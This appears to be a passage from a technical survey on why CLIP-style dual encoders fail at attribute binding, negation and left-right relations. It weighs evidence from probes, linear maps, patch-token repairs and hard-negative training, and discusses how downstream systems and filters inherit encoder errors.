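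Adding attributes to captions improved binding up to about 3.5 per digit, then made it worse. Gurung and colleagues suspect that a long list of attributes is enough to identify the image, so the model no longer needs to register which attribute belongs to which digit. This fits Lo's argument, because two long lists rarely contain exactly the same attributes.

The models trained on ideal data are also evidence against part of Kang and colleagues' argument. They compare one image vector with one text vector by cosine similarity, just as CLIP does, and the largest ones recognise the attributes and bind them almost perfectly. The trends were the same for combinations of digit and attribute not seen in training, so the models hadn't just memorised each combination.

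The experiment shows that these properties of the data can prevent binding, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributes to CLIP's failures. Digits on a black grid are far simpler than photographs, and the estimates of what is realistic come from only 100 labelled pairs.

### Hard negatives

The most direct way to strengthen the incentive is to put swapped captions into the batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with NegCLIP, which they made by fine-tuning OpenAI's smallest CLIP on COCO with captions in which they had swapped words. In Lo's terms, they raised π. The first five rows below come from Kang and colleagues, and the last recalls the CompoSET result from the previous section:

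| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, swapped properties | 50% | 61.3% | 72.4% |
| Natural Colors, objects and their colours | 50% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| CLEVR-bind, coloured shapes | 25% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| What's Up, prepositions | 25% | 31.9% | 33.2% |
| NegBench on COCO, negation | 25% | 39.2% | 31.4% |
| CompoSET, all edits | 16.7% | 4.4% | 7.0% |

NegCLIP improves most on ARO, whose false captions resemble the ones it was trained on. It does not improve on the coloured shapes of CLEVR-bind, although that test is also about binding, and it gets worse at negation. It remains far below chance on CompoSET.

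Lo found that NegCLIP scores 76% on SugarCrepe's swap tests, up from 61% for the original CLIP. But Hsieh and colleagues had reported 71% after ordinary fine-tuning, so hard negatives probably account for only about a third of the 15-point gain.

Lo also found that the text encoder's average distance between swapped captions grew from 0.237 in CLIP to 0.320 in NegCLIP. Three of four other models fine-tuned for the same purpose showed no increase. The pattern fits the idea that raising π trains the text encoder to separate swapped captions, but Lo points out that the models also differ in their data and in how many weights the fine-tuning could change.

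A model can also improve without moving captions much further apart. Two of those models, the DAC models, were fine-tuned with detailed captions. They scored 85% and 87% on SugarCrepe's swaps and replacements, compared with 77.5% for CLIP, but their swapped captions stayed about as close together as CLIP's. Their gains must come largely from how the image vectors line up with the captions.

Gurung and colleagues also tried hard negatives on their realistic digit data. Average binding accuracy rose from 51.9% to 66.9% with altered captions, and to 69.1% when altered images were added. Ideal data without hard negatives reached 82.8%, so better captions helped more than hard negatives did. One likely reason is that a caption such as "7 and blue 4" has no second colour to swap, so a method that swaps words can't turn it into a test of binding.

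### Training on single phrases

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) strengthen the incentive to learn binding without writing false captions. Their method, C²LIP, splits captions into short phrases. The individual words in a long caption are usually enough to identify its image, but those in a short phrase such as "a red couch" often aren't. Another image in the batch may well contain a couch and something else that is red, and an encoder that ignores binding would score that image highly too.

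C²LIP uses a standard grammar tool to find such phrases in each caption and adds two terms to SigLIP's loss. The first compares each phrase with the pooled vector of every image in the batch, so an image's pooled vector has to match all the phrases in its own caption. The second gives more weight to patch tokens that resemble a phrase, such as "a red couch", and training brings their weighted average closer to the phrase's vector. This rewards the encoder for combining "red" and "couch" within the patch tokens, before pooling mixes the whole scene together. The second term applies only during training, so the finished model is as fast as SigLIP.

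Pham and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP in this way on about 3 million images with detailed captions. They report the best results so far on SugarCrepe and on SugarCrepe++, where two correct captions must both score higher than the false one. Image search also improved, but ImageNet accuracy fell modestly. They attribute part of that loss to ImageNet's labeling, which covers only the most prominent object in each image.

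These gains may not come from better binding, since a model can answer many of SugarCrepe's questions without the images. A good result on CompoSET would be more convincing.

Pooling may make binding harder to learn, but it doesn't rule it out. Linear probes have recovered the links between objects and their attributes from CLIP's text vectors, and the digit models reached 99% with pooled vectors. Pham and colleagues therefore go too far when they also say that pooling causes "a complete loss" of these links.

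### Larger batches and larger models

Scale could help because a larger batch is more likely to contain a swapped caption, and a larger model has more capacity for details that reduce the loss only slightly.

In the digit experiments, the benefit of larger batches and longer vectors depended on the captions. With realistic captions, raising both the batch size and the vector length to 256 increased average binding accuracy only from 51.9% to 59.0%, with rotation reaching 74% and colour only 55%. With ideal captions, the same change raised the average from 82.8% to 99.1%. Larger batches can't supply many captions with swapped colours if most captions mention at most one colour.

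Even the large SigLIP 2 was hardly better at CompoSET's colour swaps than the smallest CLIP. Lo's measurements of text encoders suggest one reason. From OpenAI's smallest CLIP to its ViT-L/14, the average distance between swapped captions grows from 0.237 to 0.293, but the maximum possible distance grows almost as much in proportion, from 0.936 to 1.131. The larger model spreads all these captions further apart instead of separating swaps in particular. In all 13 encoders that hadn't been fine-tuned for such tasks, the average distance between swapped captions was 25% to 32% of the maximum, despite a tenfold range in encoder size.

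Char and colleagues found that enlarging only the text encoder, which has to register word order, can lower zero-shot accuracy. They attribute the decline to overfitting, as the larger text encoder fits the training captions better but works less well on new tasks. A mid-sized image encoder averaged 37.7% across 30 zero-shot tasks with a text encoder of 63 million parameters, and 38.1% with one of 18 million.

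Stronger weight decay on the text encoder, which keeps its weights small during training, reversed the decline. Models with large text encoters then matched or beat the best ones with smaller text encoders. The study shows that a better fit to ordinary captions, which seldom require binding, can make an encoder less useful elsewhere. But it tested only classification and retrieval, on models trained with at most 12 million image-text pairs, so it doesn't show what a larger text encoder would do for binding.

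## Is the missing information absent from the encoder or only out of reach?

Suppose an encoder does no better than chance at telling "a mug to the left of a table" from "a mug to the right of a table". The difference may be missing from its patch tokens. It may be present there but get lost when the encoder condenses the tokens into the pooled vector (a pooling failure). Or it may still be present in the pooled vector, but in a form that comparing the vector with a caption doesn't reveal (an access failure).

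All three cases produce the same chance-level score, but the remedies differ. If the patch tokens lack the information, only further training or another encoder can help. If pooling loses it, a system can use the patch tokens instead, which many multimodal language models already receive. If the pooled image vector contains the information but the comparison with text misses it, a search engine could keep its stored image vectors and change only the comparison.

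A toy model with three entries per vector and invented numbers shows how information can be present and still have no effect on the score:

| | Content | Side, as images record it | Side, as captions record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, mug on the left | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Photo, mug on the right | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Caption with "left" | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Caption with "right" | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Both encoders represent the side, but the image encoder puts it in the second entry and the text encoder in the third, so every photo has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with both captions. A linear probe on the photos' second entry would be right every time. Moving the captions' third entry into the second would also solve the problem, since the right pairings would then score 1 and the wrong ones 0.92.

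### Colours that captions can't reach

CLIP's vectors show this pattern for colours. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on scenes from CLEVR, a generator of computer-drawn images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each scene had two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP chose the true caption over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

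The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each shape and each encoder. The cube's probe, for example, predicted the cube's colour from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The probes averaged 96% on image vectors and 100% on text vectors. The test combinations, such as a brown cube with a blue sphere, had not appeared in training, although brown cubes had appeared in other combinations. As scenes became more crowded, accuracy on image vectors fell gradually to about 60%, while accuracy on text vectors stayed above 80%.

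To bring the two sides together, the team multiplied each text vector *v* by a matrix *A* before comparing it with the image vector *u*:

$$\text{score}=u\cdot(Av)$$

The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing. Training then adjusts its roughly 590,000 numbers to raise the scores of true captions and lower those of wrong ones, including captions with swapped colours. CLIP stays frozen. Accuracy at choosing the true caption rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR scenes held out from training, and from 50% to 94% on more realistic scenes with two coloured animals.

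This is better evidence of an access failure than the probes alone, because the improved score still comes from comparing one image vector with one text vector. The mapping also made the weights of the image and text probes more similar, as the explanation predicts. On CLEVR, their cosine similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

However, the map doesn't seem to learn a general rule for binding. On an earlier CLEVR test that keeps some colour-shape pairs, such as brown cubes, out of training, it was right 1.3% of the time. With the same scenes redistributed so that every pair appeared in training, its accuracy was 94.3%.

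The gains are also smaller on photographs. A map trained on COCO raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model from OpenAI, from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps, close to NegCLIP's 75%. A map trained without swapped captions reached 69%, so more than half of the gain came from ordinary training on COCO. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46%, which makes the map a poor choice for a system that mostly handles single objects.

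### What a successful probe proves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can find information that no existing system uses. It can even find information in an untrained network, because random weights still pass on much of the input. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) tested this with an untrained copy of CLIP. Probes had to identify both objects in a scene, each as a combination such as a colour and an animal. They succeeded for 60% of the text vectors and 71% of the image vectors, compared with 100% and 96% for the trained CLIP.

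The earlier study had a similar control, using encoders trained to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. This training should produce a bag of words, yet probes still named the right colour for 85% of the objects from text vectors and 66% from image vectors. The study took the controls' lower scores as a sign that CLIP had learned something more. That is reasonable, but a score of 85% on text would be very weak evidence that an encoder links colours to objects, since the control also reached it.

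A linear map can use the information whether CLIP learned it or merely failed to destroy it, so the distinction matters less for a repair. It matters more for claims about how CLIP works, where it helps to change the vectors and observe what happens. Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object by averaging the vectors of the scenes that contained it. The sum of two objects' vectors was a good approximation of the vector for a scene with both. These sums accounted for 75% of the variation among image vectors in the animal scenes and 90% among text vectors.

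Vector arithmetic can also edit a scene. For example, to turn the red cube blue in a scene with a red cube and a green sphere, one subtracts the vector for "red cube" from the scene's vector and adds the one for "blue cube". On CLEVR, the stored image vector nearest to the result was that of the intended scene almost every time. Subtracting both objects' vectors from a scene lowered the object probe's accuracy on images from 96% to 1%, whereas subtracting the average vectors for their separate properties lowered it only to 85%. The probes therefore rely on a part of the vector that represents each object as a whole, in addition to its separate properties.

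Captions may fail to reach that part because, as Uselis and colleagues suggest, CLIP has no simple rule for building "red cube" out of "red" and "cube". They trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of properties, then tested the networks on objects left out of training. Given enough training data, the predicted vectors had the right separate properties more than 80% of the time, but the predicted image vectors never had the right objects more than 20% of the time. If each encoder has its own code for every combination, aligning the two encoders' codes for red cubes won't help align their codes for brown ones. This fits the linear map's 1.3%, but failing to find a simple rule is only indirect evidence that there isn't one.

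Dual encoders can learn such a rule. The team trained small ones on artificial scenes, with swapped objects among the wrong answers. Once the training data covered enough of the possible objects, these encoders learned to recognise unseen combinations almost perfectly. Their vectors were close to products of the codes for the properties, as in Lo's construction.

Information about negation may also be present in the encoder but hard to reach. *Not Just What's There* plots the text vectors of sentence pairs such as "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman". The two vectors in each pair are close together but distinct, and the modules added by the paper's method are meant to draw out this small difference.

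### Left and right in simple photographs

The most detailed study of access and pooling failures, *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026), concerns telling left from right. It tested ten encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP, MetaCLIP, DFN and three sizes of SigLIP 2, starting with the What's Up photos that show an object to the left or right of a chair or table.

Their method relies on the fact that mirroring a photo exchanges left and right. They embed a photo *I* and its mirror image *FI*, then split the photo's pooled vector *z* into two parts:

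$$z^{+}=\frac{z(I)+z(FI)}{2},\qquad z^{-}=\frac{z(I)-z(FI)}{2}$$

The first part is the same for the photo and its mirror image, and the second changes sign. In the toy model above, the photo with the mug on the left splits into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0). For any linear score with weights *w*,

$$w\cdot z(I)-w\cdot z(FI)=2\,w\cdot z^{-}(I)$$

A linear score can therefore distinguish a photo from its mirror image only through $z^-$. Probes on $z^-$ distinguished left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. Probes on the whole vector had accuracies of 65% to 94%, probably because the rest of the vector adds irrelevant detail that is hard to learn to ignore from only 206 photos.

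Matching captions to photos did not recover this information. Given a caption and two photos of the same objects, one with the object on the left and one with it on the right, the ten encoders picked the correct photo 50.2% of the time on average. A second test compared each photo with its own mirror image. This test needed a control because some encoders score one of the two higher regardless of the caption. DFN scored the original photo higher 63.1% of the time with the correct caption, but also 62.1% of the time with the opposite caption. After correction for this bias, all ten encoders performed at chance.

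#### Why the captions miss

The difference between the vectors of a "left" and a "right" caption is almost at right angles to the direction that separates the photos. The cosine of the angle is at most 0.08 in size for every encoder. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use a formula to predict how often a pair of captions should pick the right photo:

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\left(\frac{\delta\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta}}\right)$$

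Here δ is the difference between the two caption vectors, Δμ is the difference between the average vectors of the "left" and "right" photos, Σ describes how much the photos vary within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ and Δμ are at right angles, the fraction is 0 and the predicted accuracy is 50%. Replacing δ with the best possible direction would give a predicted accuracy of 93.5%.

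The formula's predictions for "left" and "right" were off by 1.6 percentage points on average, but this is a weak test because nearly all the measured accuracies were close to 50%. "On" and "under" provided a stronger test, since their measured accuracies ranged from 50.5% to 72.8%. The predictions correlated with those accuracies at 0.95.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched for different wording that might still work. The best of 22 ordinary phrasings gave accuracies between 48% and 56%. They then generated a million captions for each encoder by varying the objects, the word order and the wording, selected the pair that worked best on half of the photographed objects, and tested it on the other half. Nine encoders stayed near chance, with median accuracies of 49% to 56%.

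The exception was a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder called ConvNeXt. Its best captions had a median accuracy of 67.8% over 20 ways of dividing the objects. The best caption of all was a garbled sentence that no user would type, about a blanket that "lies on the left-hand side of the the chair". A finite search can't prove that no caption works for the other encoders, but it suggests that simply rewording the prompt is unlikely to help.

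In one set of experiments, training on captions that stated a spatial relation didn't help. Across 24 small CLIP models trained from scratch, with the share of such captions varying up to 100%, accuracy on the What's Up photos averaged 50.0%.

The linear map from the colour study provides little evidence that the missing spatial information can be recovered. When trained on colours and objects, it left CLIP's score on all four What's Up prepositions at 31%. The score reached 54% when the map was trained on half of the What's Up data and tested on the other half. But a system could score up to 75% by recognising "on" and "under" and guessing between left and right, so the 54% score doesn't show that the map fixed left and right.

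The probe result also shows less than it first appears to. In these photos the chair or table stays in the centre, and only the smaller object moves. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that the smaller object's side of the frame gives the answer for 101 of 102 pairs. The pooled vector could therefore encode where that object is in the frame without encoding its position relative to the chair or table.

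### When both objects change places

To remove that clue, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects cut from COCO photos onto a plain background. They made four images of each pair by rotating the arrangement in steps of 90 degrees while keeping the objects upright. Object A is therefore to the right of B, below it, to its left or above it. The "left" and "right" images differ only in which object is in which position.

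There were 300 sets of four images. These are the ranges across the ten encoders:

| What had to be identified | Source of the answer | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, or one above the other | probe on pooled vector | 50% | 99.8–100% |
| A left of B, or right of it | probe on pooled vector | 50% | 46–59% |
| Which of the four relations | probe on pooled vector | 25% | 48–51% |
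| Which of the four relations | comparison with captions | 25% | 25–31% |
| Which of the four relations | patch tokens | 25% | 81–99% |

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou conclude that pooling keeps the axis of the arrangement but loses the order along it. More flexible classifiers did only slightly better than linear probes, and only one of 80 combinations of encoder, classifier and input exceeded 60%, reaching 61.3%. The same classifiers almost always recovered an artificial signal of similar strength that the researchers had added to the vectors, so a lack of data or flexibility probably doesn't explain the low scores.

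This argument has a gap, because the probes, as the paper describes them, receive the image vector but not the names of the objects. "The dog is left of the sofa" and "the sofa is right of the dog" describe the same picture, so a probe can give the expected answer only if something in the image shows which object counts as A. In What's Up, A is always the smaller object beside the furniture, but the paper gives no such rule for the cut-outs. If the choice is arbitrary, a probe would score 50% even on a vector that recorded each object's position perfectly. Its limit on the four relations would also be 50%, which is about what the probes score.

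The artificial signal doesn't show whether pooling loses the objects' left-right order, because the signal means the same thing in every image. The comparison with the patch tokens doesn't show this either, because the method that reads them is given both object names and the probe isn't. Giving the probe the names too, or training one probe per object as in the colour study, would answer the question. The current results show that the patch tokens encode which object is on the left, but they don't show that the pooled vector lacks this information.

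The same doubt applies to the results on cluttered photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used 1,224 statements about left and right from VSR, a benchmark built on COCO photos. Linear probes on the pooled vectors scored 47.5% to 52.7%, so the access failure found in the simple photos has not been shown for ordinary scenes. On the statements about common pairs of objects, their method for reading patch tokens scored 72% to 75%, while the probes scored 48% to 54%. Pooling may explain this gap, but so may the object names, which again were given only to the patch-token method.

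### Reading the patch tokens instead

That method can serve as a repair whichever explanation is right. An average is the same whatever the order of its terms, so pooling can easily lose track of where each patch was. The repair stores a second average in which each patch counts according to its horizontal position. If patch *j* has the vector $p_j$ and a position $x_j$ between −1 at the left edge and 1 at the right, the stored vector is

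$$X=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,p_j$$

scaled to length 1. For a query such as "a dog to the left of a sofa", the system adds $\beta\,X\cdot(t_{\text{sofa}}-t_{\text{dog}})$ to the ordinary similarity. The two *t* vectors are the embeddings of captions that name one object each, and β sets the weight of the extra term.

Take an image with three patches at positions −1, 0 and 1. Suppose their similarities to "dog" are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and their similarities to "sofa" are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Before scaling, *X* has a dot product of (−0.3 + 0.1)/3, or about −0.07, with "dog" and about 0.07 with "sofa". The difference is about 0.13, so the image's score rises for "dog to the left of a sofa" and falls by the same amount for the reverse. The word "left" only determines the sign of the extra term, so the encoder's poor vectors for "left" and "right" no longer matter.

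The patch vectors must first be comparable with text. Applying CLIP's final layers to each patch token doesn't make them so, because background patches then often match the object's name better than the object's own patches do. On the What's Up benchmark, a version built that way was right 13% of the time. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead split the encoder's own pooling step into one contribution per patch, which raised accuracy to 77% with the same CLIP model.

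They tested the repair on 118,287 COCO photos. Each query had one right photo and up to 20 wrong ones showing the same two kinds of object in the opposite order. Ordinary similarity ranked the right photo above a wrong one 51% to 53% of the time, depending on the encoder, and the repaired score did so 81% to 96% of the time. Among 21 candidates, the repaired score ranked the right photo first for 37% to 75% of the queries, up from about 5%, which is chance. The repair needs no training and doesn't change the ranking for queries that name no relation.

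A working search engine would benefit less, because each query in the main test came already divided into two objects and a relation. When the system had to extract these from freely worded sentences with a simple parser, average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%, mostly because the parser recognised only 37% of the left-right queries. On ordinary COCO captions in which the parser found a relation, the repair reduced the share of searches that ranked the right photo first from 29–53% to 19–30%. The extra term helps to reorder photos that all contain the named objects, but across a whole collection it can also raise the rank of photos that don't contain them.

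Storage also doubles or triples. An object detector that compares the positions of the two objects was about as accurate, but it must reprocess images for new queries or store all its detections.

#### Patch tokens and binding

Patch tokens also help with binding. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, built a test from CLEVR scenes in which two objects exchange colour, size or material, or the numbers of objects change places. It uses group scoring, so chance is 16.7%. They compared several ways of scoring with CLIP and with the Perception Encoder, a newer dual encoder from Meta:

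| Method | CLIP | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine similarity | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Cosine similarity after fine-tuning on COCO | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Small transformer on the pooled vectors | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Small transformer on patch and text tokens | 15.1% | 30.0% |
| Matching image crops with phrases | 24.9% | 44.7% |

The last method cuts the image into many overlapping crops and the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog". It matches each phrase and the full caption with the most similar crop, then averages the similarities. This raised CLIP's score on colour swaps from 1.5% to 76.5%. But a crop with one object removes the binding problem, because the encoder only has to recognise that object's colour. So the result doesn't show that the vectors of the whole image contained the binding.

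The small transformers are more informative. Miranda and colleagues trained them on COCO to score image-caption pairs and kept the encoders frozen, so the information had to come from the encoders' existing vectors. Only the version with access to the patch and text tokens improved on the CLEVR test. Even with that version, CLIP scored 15.1%, which is below chance, so the clearest success is the Perception Encoder's 30.0%.

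This result seems to conflict with that of the linear map, which reached 95% on two-object CLEVR scenes using only pooled vectors. But the two were scored differently, and the map was trained on such scenes, whereas the transformers were trained on photos and tested on drawn shapes. Pooled vectors may contain the binding in a form that a system has to relearn for each set of objects, as Uselis and colleagues' account implies, while patch tokens let it match each object separately.

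Access to patch tokens isn't enough. In *BindCLIP*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer that assigns the words of two competing captions to patches and limits how much any patch can contribute. On What's Up, the number of photo pairs with both arrangements matched correctly rose only from 4 to 17 out of 410. They also tried matching each word with its most similar patches, without training. This did worse than ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe because words from both captions can match the same patches, so the score measures whether things are present without linking them to each other.

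## When must a system built on an encoder repeat its errors?

Suppose an image generator receives nothing about a prompt except CLIP's pooled vector. If "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" had exactly the same vector, the generator would have the same input in both cases and no way to treat them differently. With *f* for the encoder and *g* for the rest of the system,

$$f(x_1)=f(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(f(x_1))=g(f(x_2))$$

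whatever *g* is, and however much training it has had. Generators also use random noise, so they don't draw the same picture every time, but the noise only divides the errors between the two prompts. If 70% of the pictures show a few books, at most 30% can show many.

Two different captions or photos can produce exactly the same encoder output if preprocessing makes them identical. Two captions that differ only in their last sentence may become identical if the software cuts them off at CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, and two large photos can become identical when the software shrinks them to 224 by 224 pixels. Neither the patch tokens nor further training can then recover the difference.

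In most of the failures described so far, the vectors are close but not equal. The argument above does not apply to pairs known only to exceed a similarity threshold, such as MultiMon's 0.88 or the 0.95 used to find CLIP-blind pairs.

### How far apart two similar vectors are

The distance between two vectors of length 1 follows from their cosine similarity:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}$$

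At a similarity of 0.95 the distance is 0.32, and at 0.88 it is 0.49. Whether a trained classifier can use that gap depends on how much the vectors vary for other reasons. Suppose that changing "few" to "many" always moves a caption's vector by the same distance *d* in the same direction. Captions also differ in subject and wording, which spreads them out along that direction with a standard deviation of σ. If the spread follows a normal curve, a cutoff halfway between the two groups has an accuracy of Φ(*d*/2σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution:

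| Cosine similarity | Distance | Accuracy, σ = 0.05 | Accuracy, σ = 0.1 | Accuracy, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.49 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 89.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 99.9% | 94.3% | 78.5% |
| 0.995 | 0.10 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |

A σ of 0.05 is not unusually small. The total variance of unit vectors can't exceed 1, so the average variance over 512 perpendicular directions is at most 1/512, a standard deviation of 0.044. But the spread along the direction that matters may be much larger. The calculation also fails if the same change of wording moves different captions in different directions, as Uselis and colleagues' results suggest for binding. The classifier would then need examples of each combination.

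Li, Koh and Du (2024) give a small example in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*. The vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.989, but their entries are in opposite order. Subtracting the last entry from the first gives −2 for one vector and 2 for the other, so even a linear classifier can separate them.

High similarities between texts are also normal for CLIP. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) measured similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between prompts. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that image vectors and text vectors occupy separate cones in CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, so two captions usually resemble each other more than either resembles an image. If a component shared by all captions gives unrelated captions a similarity of 0.80, removing that component lowers a similarity of 0.88 to 0.40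 and one of 0.95 to 0.75. The pairs above MultiMon's threshold of 0.88 therefore include many that a trained network could separate.

#### Rebuilding captions from one vector

Researchers can directly test how much information a pooled text vector holds. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained T5 to reconstruct captions from CLIP's pooled vectors alone. They trained it on about 3 million web captions and tested it on 18,100 new ones, many deliberately odd, such as "a crab lifting a rhino".

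From the single vector that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 produces for each caption, T5 reproduced 28.5% of captions word for word, excluding captions with numbers or negation. It reproduced 82% of captions like "an orange cat" but 18% of captions like "a cat to the left of a dog". It reproduced none of the captions with two numbers, such as "two cats and four dogs". An encoder that Kamath and colleagues trained for reconstruction reached 92.9%, so the limit doesn't come from using a single vector, although that encoder's vectors had 1,024 entries and CLIP's had 768.

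They conclude that a system can't handle a distinction well unless T5 can recover it from the text vector, and that recovery alone isn't enough. The first claim is too strong. T5 was right 24% of the time for captions such as "an orange cat and a brown dog", but in captions about simple shapes, the linear probes described earlier recovered colours from the same model's text vectors almost perfectly. T5 also did worse on "a cat" (33%) than on "an orange cat", because it tended to add details that weren't in the caption. The scores therefore partly reflect what T5 learned to write from web captions, and a network trained on a particular distinction may recover more.

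### What the system receives and what its training rewards

When vectors are close but not equal, whether a system repeats the error depends on its design. A system that receives every token vector has more information than one that receives only the pooled vector. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* relies on what it calls the "CLIP embedding bottleneck" to find failures without running any generators. It measures similarity between pooled vectors, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives the token vectors, and "few" and "many" are different tokens. The generator may still draw the same shelf for both prompts, but only testing the generator can show that.

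High similarity between image vectors needn't lead to failure either. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 was right 99% of the time on the What's Up photos of objects to the left or right of furniture, while CLIP, with the same image encoder, was right 49% of the time. The pooled vectors of those photos have an average similarity of 0.995. This result doesn't show that a network can separate the pooled vectors, because LLaVA receives the patch tokens. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's probes are better evidence that one can.

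It also matters whether the builders freeze the encoder. If they do, only the rest of the system can adapt. If they train the encoder too, training on errors in the final output can push the two vectors apart.

A second encoder can supply what the first one lacks. FLUX.1 takes a pooled vector from CLIP and token vectors from T5, so two prompts with the same CLIP vector can still produce different pictures. This works only if the second encoder separates the inputs and the rest of the system learns to use the difference. Sometimes the system doesn't need a second encoder. Li and colleagues gave the image more weight while LLaVA generated its answer, and got the same score on MMVP that earlier researchers had got by adding DINOv2's features.

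Finally, training has to reward the distinction. About 13,000 of LLaVA-1.5's training examples, or 1%, contain phrases with "left" or "right". A wider range of prepositions accounts for less than 0.22% of LAION's English captions. But suitable data didn't fix CLIP. Its accuracy on the same photos was 50.5% after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on LLaVA's data and extra captions with "left" and "right" swapped. They kept the image encoder frozen and used batches of only 512, so larger-scale training might do better. Still, the result suggests that how a system compares images with text can matter as much as its data.

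### Component, filter or judge

The systems discussed so far contain the encoder and use it to process every input. An encoder can also affect a system that doesn't contain it, by selecting or labelling that system's training data or by scoring its results.

#### Filters and teachers

A model trained on CLIP-filtered data still receives the original images and text, so the bottleneck argument doesn't apply. What the model inherits depends on the kind of error. For example, a dataset might have 100 captions that mention left or right, 20 of them wrong. If the filter can't detect the mistake and keeps half of the correct captions and half of the wrong ones, 40 correct and 10 wrong captions remain. The share of errors is still 20%, so filtering has neither improved nor worsened the data.

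A bias does make the data worse. CLIP tends to score "no dog" higher for a photo with a dog than for one without. In an invented example, a collection has 100 true captions of this kind and 10 false ones, and the filter keeps 30% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. The share of false captions then rises from 9% to 17%. Westerhoff and colleagues' comparison of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data fits this pattern.

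A model that helps label another model's training data can pass on its mistakes more directly. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) compared two systems that outline organs in medical scans, one trained partly on labels made with the other's help. Across 60 CT scans, the two systems' accuracy had a correlation of 0.976, almost as high as the 0.988 between two versions of the same system. The systems also share a basic design, so the labels may not be the main reason for the high correlation.

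#### Judges

An encoder used to evaluate generated images can miss errors, though it doesn't cause them. If the CLIP score barely changes when a picture shows four dogs instead of three, a developer who uses that score to choose between two generators has no reason to prefer the one that counts correctly. The problem is worse when the generator also uses CLIP, because the score is then least sensitive to the differences that the generator is most likely to get wrong.

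#### Why repairing the encoder isn't enough

A developer can replace a judge at any time, but earlier choices based on its scores remain. Replacing a filter helps only if the developer selects the data again and retrains the model. A component is also hard to replace. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* points out that repairing CLIP's embeddings would not repair the systems built on it, because most would need retraining on the new embeddings.

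Suppose a toy encoder represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0, 1), and a generator has learned to draw a dog for the first vector and a cat for the second. Retraining the encoder might swap the two vectors. Every cosine similarity between captions would stay the same, but the old generator would now draw cats for "dog". Retraining could instead leave the old vectors almost unchanged and only move "few" and "many" further apart. The generator would keep working, but if it had never learned to respond to that difference, its pictures might not change.

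A repair such as the linear map described earlier is easier to apply to a search engine that only compares vectors, because the engine has no network after the encoder to retrain.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Products that use the same encoder may fail on the same inputs, so a user who switches from one to another may gain little. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They prove that monoculture can do harm even without the usual worry, drawn by analogy with farming, that a single unexpected shock hits everyone at once.

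In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants, in random order. Each can use its own ranking or an algorithm's more accurate one. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often get an independent first choice, which can be better. The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second.
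- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Then, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is an algorithm more accurate than those rankings that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither adopted it.

This result depends on competition for a limited supply, so it doesn't carry over to most uses of CLIP. Two search engines, for example, can return the same photo. Even for hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on the loss for a related market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

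#### Do shared components lead to shared failures?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a version that applies more directly to encoders. Their hypothesis is that systems with shared components will more often fail the same people. To measure this, they divide the observed rate at which all systems fail together by the rate expected from independent errors:

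$$H=\frac{P(\text{all systems fail})}{\prod_i P(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

If two products are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. If both are wrong in 4% of cases, *H* is 4, and if they always fail together, *H* is 10.

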